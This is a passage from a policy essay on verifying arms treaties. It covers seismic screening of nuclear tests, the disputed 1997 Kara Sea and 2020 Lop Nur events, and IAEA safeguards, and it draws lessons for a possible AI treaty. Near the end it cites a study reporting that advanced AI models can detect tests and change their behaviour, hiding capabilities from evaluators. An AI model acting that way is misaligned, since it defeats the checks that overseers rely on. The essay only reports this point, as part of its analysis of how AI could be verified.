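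Ms = mb − 0.64

For an mb of 4.5 it gives 3.86. The table compares the three estimates of the 2009 test's surface-wave magnitude with both lines. A positive number means the event falls on the earthquake side.

| Source of the Ms estimate | Ms | Against the old line (3.43) | Against the revised line (3.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's bulletin | 3.60 | +0.17 | −0.26 |
| Koch, with seven more stations | 3.74 | +0.31 | −0.12 |
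| Koch, German network | about 3.84 | +0.41 | −0.02 |

The revised line keeps the test on the list in every case, though with the German readings the test falls almost on the line, and only the margin of error would again keep it on the list.

The change matters most for small events. At an mb of 4.0, the revision raises the line from an Ms of 2.80 to 3.36, so an event with an Ms of 3.1 moves from the earthquake side to the suspicious side. The two lines cross at an mb of about 6.2, far above that of any nuclear test a state could hope to hide. The revision also leaves more small earthquakes on the list. *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions Using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025), citing the 2012 paper, reports that the magnitude test screens out only about 40 per cent of events as earthquakes. It adds that some shallow earthquakes on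 sloping faults look very like explosions on this and other tests.

### Who interprets when a formula decides

The United States assumed in Geneva that a technical centre could process data and leave interpretation to governments. The magnitude test makes that hard to believe, because whoever sets the line does a large part of the interpreting. Someone had to choose the slope and height of the line, the width of the margin and the floor of mb 3.5. Each choice settles in advance how certain kinds of event will look to a government that reads only the screened list. The same recordings of North Korea's 2009 test resemble those of an earthquake under one line but not under the other.

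Newer methods involve choices of this kind too. Ogden and colleagues at Blacknest estimate how the rock moved at the source of an event, as the centre's planned software for expert requests will. They tried this method on North Korea's six tests and on a later event at the same site that seismologists believe was a collapse. Their best solution for the later event showed the rock moving inwards, as it would in a collapse. When they filtered the recordings to a somewhat higher range of frequencies, the solution looked like an explosion. It fitted the recordings less well, but they did not consider the fit unreasonable.

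Negotiators had already seen a technical number take on a political meaning. When the experts designed the network around a 1-kiloton explosion, some delegations worried that the nuclear powers would feel free to test up to that size. Marshall had to explain that the figure was a guide for building a cost-effective system and did not permit any testing.

The best reply to these criticisms is that outsiders can check a published rule, as they did with this one. Koch worked at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences, and the German national data centre sponsored his study. He downloaded the recordings from the centre in Vienna, repeated its calculation and found the weak station and the directional bias. A British government laboratory produced the revised line. Neither had to trust the secretariat's staff, because the formula, the data and the bulletin were open to them. An expert's unexplained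 opinion that the event "looked like an explosion" would have given them much less to check. Agreed rules also protect an accused state, since the secretariat cannot quietly apply a stricter standard to one country's tremors.

That seems right to me as far as it goes.

These checks have practical limits. Both came from wealthy countries with experienced seismologists, and both relied on North Korea's announcement that it had set off a bomb. Without announced tests to compare against, the old screening line might have stayed in use much longer.

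Seismologists can also check a proposed screening line against decades of known explosions from the years when testing was legal. Screening for radioactive xenon has less data behind it, and in *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening*, Liu, Kunkle and colleagues (2024) were still working out where its thresholds should lie. An AI treaty would start with even less data, since there would be few if any confirmed violations on which to test a rule about power readings.

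A line with two constants is also unusually easy to audit, because anyone with the two magnitudes can check the result by hand. If the members of an AI treaty adopted a trained model as their filter, they would need its data, its settings and a lot of computing power to do what Koch did with one set of recordings. Publishing the model would still be worthwhile, but only a few governments could make much use of it.

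## Two disputed tremors: the Kara Sea in 1997 and Lop Nur in 2020

North Korea announced its nuclear tests, but in two other cases American officials interpreted a small tremor near a rival's test site as a secret explosion. The rival denied it both times. In 1997 they suspected Russia, and within about two months seismologists outside government had good evidence that the tremor was an earthquake. In February 2026 they accused China over a tremor from June 2020, and that dispute is still open.

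### An earthquake under the Kara Sea

Early on 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons until 1990. The prototype data centre in Virginia, the forerunner of the one now in Vienna, located it automatically about an hour later. Richards and Kim (1997), two seismologists at Columbia University, report in *Nature* that the centre's analysts reviewed the event a few days later and changed the location very little. That location was roughly 100 kilometres from the test site, under some 400 metres of water, and its margin of error did not reach land. A nuclear test there would have needed a vast drilling operation at sea.

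CIA analysts first told senior officials in Washington that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. On 28 August the Washington Times reported the suspicion, and a Pentagon spokesman said that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the Russian test range, but that the government had reached no conclusion. Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake. By the next day a Republican senator, Jon Kyl, was talking about "Russian violations", according to Cerniello's *U.S. Investigating Seismic Event Near Russian Nuclear Test Site*.

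The tremor was harder to identify because the nearest station in the treaty's network, at Karasjok in northern Norway, had shut for repairs. Six others detected it, but none had both recordings of old tests for comparison and a location close enough to record the high-frequency waves that distinguish small explosions from small earthquakes. Seismologists therefore used KEV, a station in northern Finland that belongs to an open research network and had recorded Soviet tests.

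The event was fairly simple to locate from KEV's recordings. Compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, travel faster than shear waves, which shake it from side to side, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. For the August event the gap was about eight seconds longer than for a Soviet nuclear test of October 1990. By Richards and Kim's figures, the event was 1,127 kilometres from KEV and the 1990 test was 1,048 kilometres away, so the event could not have happened at the test site.

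The waveforms provided separate evidence that the August event was an earthquake. Earthquakes produce weaker compressional waves, relative to their shear waves, than explosions do, and this event's compressional waves were relatively weak. An aftershock followed about four hours later, which is common after earthquakes, and stations would not have detected one after a small nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, a study using KEV and a second open station, also placed the source under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres south-east of the test site.

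### Eleven weeks in Washington

Part of the US government agreed fairly early. By 19 September a classified Air Force report had called the tremor most likely a small earthquake, according to Nilsen (1997), writing for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona. But in late September an official at a Pentagon agency still called the event "unresolved", and one at the National Security Council said it could be interpreted in other ways. The director of the prototype data centre had the Pentagon's permission to present the network's data at a research symposium on 25 September, but the permission was withdrawn. Richards and Kim suspected that the reason was bureaucratic caution.

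The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) gave the official answer on 4 November. A panel of four experts had concluded that the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. They would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. That put the government at odds with many respected seismologists, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). One of them, Lynn Sykes of Columbia, had said in October that verification experts in four countries strongly agreed it was a small earthquake.

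The CIA's text also suggests why its analysts went wrong. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. Russia's minister had also admitted to experiments there, of a kind that produces no nuclear yield and that the treaty allows. So American analysts probably knew about activity at the site when the tremor came and connected the two. The agency said that its quick judgements depend on intelligence it already holds. An analyst with only the recordings would have started from a tremor under the sea. In this case, the secret information that a state has and a secretariat lacks seems to have made the state's reading worse.

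Outside researchers used open data to correct Washington, but not really by the route the treaty provides. Many of them could not get the treaty network's recordings, and the prototype centre's director could not show the recordings without the Pentagon's consent. They could rely instead on the more than 10,000 seismographs that, by Richards and Kim's count, record earthquakes for research around the world. Outsiders would have no similar network to fall back on under an AI treaty, because nobody runs thousands of power meters on data centres for research.

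Richards and Kim thought the case proved that the system worked, since it showed that stations could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3 or lower. Critics of the treaty drew the opposite lesson. President Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September, while his officials were still undecided about the tremor. Rombach (2026) recalls in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* that the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts that anyone could verify a ban in Russia and China. One tremor can't have decided that vote, but the officials' long hesitation surely didn't improve the treaty's chances.

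### Lop Nur and the secretariat's two statements

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese military had muffled the blast to hide it from seismic stations. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

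Robert Floyd, the Executive Secretary who heads the test ban's secretariat, replied the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had not detected "any event consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed that finding. He also said that the network could detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

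Five days later Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, repeated Floyd's words almost exactly and said they "fully" demonstrated that the accusation was groundless, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He said the United States was using the charge as a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would resume "on an equal basis" with other countries.

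On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in Washington that a treaty station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at the Lop Nur test grounds, 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit mining blasts or an earthquake, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

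Floyd then said in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 UTC that day, and he gave their coordinates. Both were far below 500 tonnes, he said, and with this data alone it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

Floyd's wording on 6 February was too strong, and the Chinese ambassador took full advantage of it. If nobody can tell what caused the two events, nobody can say that they were inconsistent with a nuclear test. The two statements can be read as consistent, because on 6 February Floyd was answering reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and the network had recorded nothing of that size. But the American claim was that China had made a large blast look small, so small signals did not rule out a test of that size.

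Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the secretariat took more than ten days to mention the two events, and suggests that it may have been in contact with the Americans. Alternatively, the staff may have had only a date on 6 February. Kitov found just one event in the region in the reviewed bulletin for those days, a tremor of magnitude 3.87 at 10:38 on 22 June. A signal from a single station does not qualify for the bulletin. By 17 February the staff had a time and a station, and Floyd's reply opens with "the specific time of 9:18am". A government that read only the bulletin in 2020 would have seen no sign of the disputed signal, but could have found it by searching the raw data.

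### What outsiders could add

Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, reported that it had found the signal independently. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which favours an explosion and is the reverse of the Kara Sea pattern. But NORSAR cautioned that earthquakes can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. A fault sends out strong shear waves in some directions and weak ones in others, and nobody can tell from a single station which kind of direction it lies in. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute a test. Yeaw was a little more cautious on 23 February, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that it was "a probable explosion", as Newsday reported.

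The location is just as doubtful. Yeaw put the event at the test site, but according to Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, Floyd's coordinates put both events more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge. In 1997 a similar distance settled the scientific argument because several stations agreed on it and the margin of error excluded the test site. For Lop Nur, NORSAR said the position could not be tightly constrained. Floyd published his coordinates to a hundredth of a degree, about a kilometre, with no margin of error, which makes them look far more exact than they can be.

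Kitov re-examined the recordings using waveform cross-correlation, which searches a station's continuous recording for shapes that match the recording of a known past event, called a template. Waves from two nearby events travel through the same rock, so their recordings look alike. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than the standard detector's usual threshold. Kitov chose 76 templates from the bulletin, covering a wide area around Lop Nur. He searched 21 to 23 June because the news reports he used did not make clear which time zone the date was in. His program accepted an event only if the arrival times fitted a single source to within two seconds and the signals came from stations that usually record events in that spot.

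It found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., mostly in places with a history of tremors, so Kitov thinks most came from open-cast mines and other industrial work. Analysts have not yet reviewed the events. If he is right, the region produces about ten small events a day, nearly all missing from the bulletin, and a weak signal at 9:18 a.m. is not unusual in itself.

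The study doesn't rule out a Chinese test, however. Kitov did not match any of the 30 events to the American claim, and his templates date from 2003 onward, after China's last announced test in 1996. A program that looks for repeats of known mining blasts and earthquakes could easily miss an explosion in a new cavity some distance from them. Recordings of China's old tests would make better templates. Liang cites two researchers at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, who argued in 2020 that such recordings might reveal new explosions of only a few tons at a known test site.

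Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. The images neither confirm nor rule out a test, which could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without marking the surface. They also searched geological databases and found no seismic event at the site on the day of the alleged test. The nearest candidate was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, which from its timing must be the tremor in the bulletin.

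### The argument about muffled explosions

The American case depends on decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock and distant stations record a much weaker signal. The method worked when the United States and the Soviet Union tried it with real nuclear devices. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which says decoupling can reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in most rock, with a record of 70 in salt. Kitov cites a factor of only 5 to 10 for tunnel-shaped cavities.

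NORSAR estimated that the signal matched an ordinary explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes, and the US State Department estimated about 10. The table multiplies these estimates by the decoupling factors to show how many tonnes a hidden explosion might have been.

| Size the signal suggests | Tunnel (×10) | Cavity in rock (×20 to ×40) | Cavity in salt (×70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 60 to 120 | 210 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 to 400 | 700 |
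| 15 | 150 | 300 to 600 | 1,050 |

The column that applies depends on Lop Nur's geology, and the sources disagree about whether it suits decoupling. Rodgers and Bermudez think it does because the site is built into a salt lake, while Liang points out that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock.

In August, Rombach, writing for SWP, a German foreign policy institute, used the middle column to get a yield of 200 to 400 tons. He argued that such a high yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because legal experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. But he gets that yield only by assuming that someone set off a bomb in a cavity. Without that assumption, there is just a weak signal of a size that a small earthquake or a mining blast could also produce.

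The 12-second gap gives him a better argument. The cavity left by an explosion may collapse and send out a second signal, and the station in Kazakhstan recorded two. A collapse would also reconcile Yeaw's single explosion with Floyd's two events. The published coordinates don't support this explanation, since they put the events about 59 kilometres apart and a collapse would happen at the site of the explosion. But the coordinates are too imprecise to rule it out.

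Rombach concludes that the evidence is inconclusive but that Germany should take the charge seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. China could hardly prove that nothing happened underground on one day six years ago, but it could have been more open in other ways. Yeaw says it refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States accepts near its site in Nevada, and it declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the Nevada site.

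Some of the American evidence may be secret. Yeaw declined to say whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. The Washington Post reported in March that US intelligence agencies believe China has run a series of very small tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media. Other governments can't check that belief, though they have some reason to want to, because prior intelligence skewed the American reading of the Kara Sea tremor.

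On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that the data will go into US models and detection algorithms. If the United States doesn't share the results, it will be better able to make the next accusation, but other states will be no better able to check it. Such experiments can also cause suspicion. Rusten notes that Russia and others questioned similar US explosions in 2023 and 2024.

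### What "we cannot tell" costs the secretariat

Each government used the parts of the secretariat's work that suited it. The Americans used the data from the station in Kazakhstan and ignored the secretariat's caution about it. The Chinese used Floyd's words of 6 February. His statement of 17 February was much harder to exploit, because it did not support either side, and NORSAR's independent analysis agreed with it two days later. When the secretariat admits that it can't tell what caused an event, its statement holds up when outsiders check the recordings, and it keeps the trust of the two most powerful signatories.

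The admission also shows that the network cannot reliably detect explosions below a certain size. Floyd used this limit to argue for bringing the treaty into force, which would make consultation and inspections possible. He told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the network cannot determine the origin of everything it records, and that the negotiators never meant it to stand alone (Floyd 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). According to the CTBTO, reliable detection below 500 tonnes would take many more stations or much more powerful analysis. Both cost money, and Rombach reports that the US contribution for 2026 was still outstanding.

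An inspection might not have settled this case anyway. A single inspection area, limited to 50 kilometres across, could not have covered both of Floyd's locations, let alone the test site as well. The United States would have had to choose a location based on data from one station. It also made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event, by which time most of the short-lived radioactive traces that inspectors look for would have decayed.

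The secretariat could have said more without making the final judgement that the treaty leaves to governments. NORSAR told the public which feature of the signal favoured an explosion and why one station was not enough to rely on it. Floyd's statement gave the time and place of the events and described them as small. A large state with its own seismologists lost nothing by this, but a small one had to learn the most useful facts about the signal from a foundation in Norway, a NATO member and an ally of the accuser.

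## Nuclear safeguards: a secretariat that keeps the data and draws the conclusions

Under the test ban, governments may all look at the recordings and don't have to accept the staff's opinion of them. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspectors collect evidence that other governments mostly never see, and the secretariat decides each year what that evidence shows about each state. If the secretariat reports a serious problem, the Board of Governors, a council of 35 member states, decides whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement.

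Nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to make them. The treaty requires each of them to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that all the state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The agency calls these checks "safeguards."

### From the accounts to a conclusion

Take a hypothetical plant that handles plutonium. The operator keeps accounts, the government sends them to Vienna, and the arithmetic is that of a shop's stocktaking:

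missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant began the year with 50 kilograms of plutonium, received 1,000 and shipped 980, it should hold 70. Inspectors measure the stock and find 64. The missing six kilograms might have been stolen, or the gap might be a measurement error, since an error of 1 per cent on that much plutonium comes to about 10 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so at a plant this size the accounts alone could not rule out the theft of enough to make one.

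Most of what the agency knows still comes from countries' accounts of their nuclear material. It received about 700,000 entries a year in 2014, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Staff match the entries against each other, checking, for example, that a shipment one country reports sending appears in another country's receipts. Inspectors also take their own measurements, and statisticians compare these with the operator's to estimate each side's errors separately.

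Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. In 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

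Safeguards require a decision about how hard to look, just as the test ban required a choice of screening line. Under the IAEA's traditional criteria, inspectors visit often enough to notice the sudden loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. The limit is three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Depending on the material and the purpose of the visit, inspectors plan each check to have a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, meaning the removal of material for weapons.

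Environmental samples can reveal activities missing from the accounts. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories analyse the particles that stick to it. If a state has declared that a plant makes only low-enriched fuel and a sample contains a particle of highly enriched uranium, staff first check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere. They then ask the state to explain the particle.

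The agency adds information from outside its inspections, such as scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. It acquired more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025. Third parties, usually other governments, also provide some information, which can include intelligence from their national technical means.

For each state, a group of secretariat staff, led by a country officer, combines this information and looks for inconsistencies. A published paper might describe experiments with uranium that the state never listed, or a satellite picture might show a building missing from its site map. The group raises such questions with the state and then writes an evaluation, which the group's director must approve. A committee reviews the evaluation and recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the results for all states to the board. In an ordinary year, governments do none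 of the interpreting. The board "takes note" of the yearly report and authorises a public summary.

### Two levels of conclusion

The secretariat can reach a narrower or a broader conclusion about a state with a comprehensive agreement. The narrower one is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, so nobody seems to have diverted it. The broader one is that all nuclear material did, including any the state might have hidden.

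The staff draw the broader conclusion only for states that have accepted an additional protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. It covers uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. It also lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice. Without it, the staff think they have too little information to draw that conclusion.

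The IAEA has published a full breakdown for 2024, when it applied safeguards in 190 states.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material did; the search for undeclared material was unfinished | 61 |
| Declared material did; the state had no additional protocol | 31 |
| The items under safeguards did (India, Israel and Pakistan, which have limited agreements) | 3 |
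| Material in selected facilities did, or left safeguards as the agreement allows (the five nuclear powers in the NPT) | 5 |
| No conclusion | 15 |

The 15 states at the bottom had an old exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material. It suspends most of the agency's right to check, so the staff stopped drawing conclusions about them. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that, for 2025, 75 states again had the broader conclusion and the search was unfinished in 63.

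A state can fail to receive the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. Ukraine did not receive it again for 2025 because inspectors could not reach some of its declared material, for reasons outside its control, but the agency found no cause for concern in the country. For Iran, the agency could not draw even the narrower conclusion about material at several sites, and it reported the country to the UN Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

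The secretariat draws the broader conclusion after completing the planned checks and finding "no indication" of hidden material. It calls the result credible assurance and concedes that absolute assurance is impossible. The test ban's secretariat is not allowed to offer even that much, so Floyd could not have announced that China's activities were peaceful, even if every recording had supported that claim.

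### Who sees the evidence

The model text behind all comprehensive agreements forbids the agency from passing what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The agency may give the board specific information about a state, but only as much as its safeguards work requires. The IAEA says secretariat staff have access to this information "only if needed by reason of official duties in connection with safeguards". The safeguards department runs its own computer network, and employees must keep its information secret even after they leave.

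An inspected state therefore receives statements about the checks on its own territory and the agency's conclusions from those checks. The board receives the yearly report, and the public gets the summary. Other governments don't see the camera footage, the laboratory results or the evaluation unless the Director General thinks a case is serious enough to put some of the evidence before the board. An outsider can't tell which of the 63 unfinished searches are held up by paperwork and which worry the staff.

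This secrecy is probably why states and companies let inspectors in. A company can show a valuable enrichment process to an inspector who must keep it confidential, but it would not agree to send the design to 190 governments, some of which might use it to build a bomb.

Because the agency keeps the data, nobody outside can repeat its analysis. Koch could download the recordings of North Korea's 2009 test and find the weak station in the average. Morocco received the broader conclusion for the first time in 2024, but a German laboratory that doubted it would have no data to download. The agency relies on internal reviews and on auditors from outside the department, who check its procedures. A government without nuclear experts loses little from this arrangement and gains a judgement it could never have reached alone.

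### The quarrel over the secretariat's discretion

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a secret weapons programme. For twenty years the agency had mostly checked the material and facilities that states declared. The board then told the secretariat to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it approved the model for additional protocols.

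The secretariat then began to plan its checks around each state as a whole, an approach it called the State-level concept. Under the traditional criteria, inspections depended largely on the type of facility and the amount of material, whichever country they were in. Under the new approach, staff ask how a particular state could get material for a bomb and look hardest along those routes. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state whose only facility is a reactor. The state could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant, so staff would read its research papers and take samples at its research institutes for signs of such work. Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency until 2013, explains in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that if staff were satisfied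 that no hidden plant existed, they could visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times.

There was a good financial case for this. By 2014 the 53 states with tailored approaches held 75 per cent of all safeguarded material and used about half of the safeguards budget, while the 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement held 2 per cent of the material and used more than a fifth of the budget. But the approach let the secretariat decide, on its own reading of the evidence, that one country needed fewer inspections than another.

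Russia challenged the concept in 2012, and some other states shared its concerns. Rockwood was surprised because Russia, as a nuclear power, has no comprehensive agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. The critics asked what counted as relevant information, whether the staff would make political judgements, and why the secretariat was going ahead without the approval of the board or the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. Some even denied that the agency had any right to look for undeclared material in a state without an additional protocol. Rockwood calls that argument disingenuous because the negotiators of the model agreement had explicitly rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what states reported.

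Russia's objection to intelligence was the stronger one. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, argued that interested parties invent allegations to put pressure on a state, and that an intelligence service might use the inspectors to check its own information, turning the safeguards department into "their branch". He said that members had not given the secretariat a "blank check", and that it should disclose the origin of any information beyond its own inspection findings and defend that information in open discussion at the board. He also thought some of the staff's factors, such as how well a state cooperates, were matters of opinion.

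The secretariat answered in two reports. The first, in August 2013, ran to 11 pages and listed six factors that could shape the inspections in a state, including its nuclear facilities, the type of agreement it had signed and its cooperation with inspectors. The secretariat promised that staff would not use them to grade states or guess at a government's intentions. Members wanted more detail, so the secretariat held six technical meetings with them and produced a report of more than 60 pages in August 2014. It promised in that report not to create new rights or obligations or use any factors beyond the six.

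The secretariat responded to concerns about intelligence mainly by asking for trust. It said that information from third parties was a very small part of the total, and that staff always checked it and raised it with the state concerned first. They had found some of it accurate and some not credible. The IAEA's record gave these assurances some support, because in March 2003 it had told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. But the secretariat did not agree to reveal its sources to the board.

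If governments knew the board would hear where their intelligence came from, they would often withhold it, and the agency might miss another secret weapons program like Iraq's. But if the sources stay secret, the accused state has to answer a charge without knowing who made it or why.

In September 2014 the General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus that required the secretariat to consult each state closely about its approach, get the state's agreement to the practical arrangements for checks on its territory, and keep reporting on its progress. The board took note of the 2014 report, which in the agency's usage, Rockwood explains, means neither approval nor disapproval. So the staff kept control of the evidence and the evaluation, while governments gained a stronger say in how inspectors work on their territory.

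Russia still considered the question of intelligence open. In a later statement, reproduced by Iran Watch, it complained that the agency still had no clear rules on information from third countries, although Russia had raised the matter for years.

The secretariat has since replaced some of its discretion with standard rules. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), staff now estimate how long each route to a bomb would take a state, using standard times for a model secret plant. Routes of two years or less count as near term, and shorter routes get more checks. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped develop the method, which covered 45 states by June 2025. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of those states. As with the test ban's screening formulas,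 governments may find it easier to accept a judgement if their own experts helped write the rule behind it.

### South Korea, Syria and the board

The board has reached quite different decisions on states that had each failed to declare nuclear activities.

In August 2004, soon after its additional protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA about experiments it had never declared. In 2000 its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. In the early 1980s others had separated a little plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, called the failures to report a matter of serious concern. In November the board agreed, but noted that the quantities were small and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

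In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States said was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria blamed Israeli missiles, admitted nothing and refused further access to the site. In May 2011 the secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Two weeks later the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action. In 2025 the agency's head still counted Syria among its key tests (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests*, 2025).

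The technical evidence was firmer against South Korea, which had confessed, but there are fair reasons for treating Syria more harshly. A working reactor could have made plutonium for bombs, whereas South Korea's case involved 200 milligrams of uranium, too little for a bomb, and South Korea had come forward and cooperated.

Voluntary disclosure can't fully explain why South Korea was not reported to the Security Council, because Romania also came forward voluntarily and was reported. In 1992 Romania's new government told the agency about breaches by the former regime. According to Rockwood, the board took note of a report on non-compliance and asked the Director General to send it to the Security Council "for information purposes". The board did not vote, but nobody objected to the chairman's summary. The outcomes probably differed partly because Romania's new leaders could blame a dictator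 they had overthrown, while South Korea's government was an American ally with a large nuclear industry and much to lose.

The voting rule mattered too. The resolution on Syria passed easily with 17 votes, fewer than half of the board's 35 seats, because abstentions don't count. The test ban treaty requires 30 of 51 executive council members to approve an inspection. The same proportion of the IAEA's board would be 21, so under that rule the resolution would have failed.

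### Counting plutonium and counting AI

People who propose an "IAEA for AI" usually want this kind of secretariat, with its own inspectors and its own conclusions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the IAEA's authority depends on physical things. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure the make-up of uranium, and they don't need to be more intelligent than what they inspect. AI capability can't be counted in the same way. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if the model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Rost adds that advanced models, unlike nuclear material, can detect a test, with accuracy of up to 80 per cent, and change their behaviour.

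The IAEA can't prove that a state has no hidden nuclear activities, just as AI evaluators can't prove that a model has no hidden skill. It bases its broader conclusion on a search that found nothing. But its inspectors have good places to look, because making bomb material takes special equipment and tends to leave particles behind. Nobody has a comparable list of places to look for a hidden skill inside a model.

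The objection is much weaker against a treaty that limits computing, like the imagined cap on training runs. Chips are physical objects, so a secretariat could keep accounts of them from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard, much as the IAEA's does for plutonium. An inspector could count them without understanding the models they run.

Those accounts would reveal less than the nuclear ones, however, because stealing plutonium reduces the stock, while using declared chips for a forbidden training run leaves the number of chips unchanged. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the secret production of extra plutonium in a declared reactor. The IAEA treats detecting this as a separate task from detecting theft, and its inspectors rely on cameras, samples and knowledge of the plant's design to do it. For AI, the secretariat would need some record of how the chips had been used, which operators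 would regard as their most sensitive commercial secrets.

Nuclear thresholds are also steadier. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as they are today, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Members of an AI treaty would have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they would reopen the argument about its level.

Consent may be the hardest part of this model to transfer to AI. The United States and China, the two states that matter most for AI, are among the five nuclear powers listed separately in the 2024 table. They voluntarily opened selected facilities to inspectors, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from safeguards. The secretariat's broad powers of judgement apply to other countries. Under an AI treaty on this model, the United States and China would have to accept those powers over their own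 laboratories, which they have never done for their nuclear programmes.

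## Iran: from shared intelligence to a vote

Intelligence from other governments is normally a small part of the evidence in nuclear safeguards, but it supplied most of the early detail in the IAEA's investigation of possible weapons work in Iran. The inquiry later turned to uranium that inspectors had detected themselves, and in June 2025 the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance.

### The "alleged studies"

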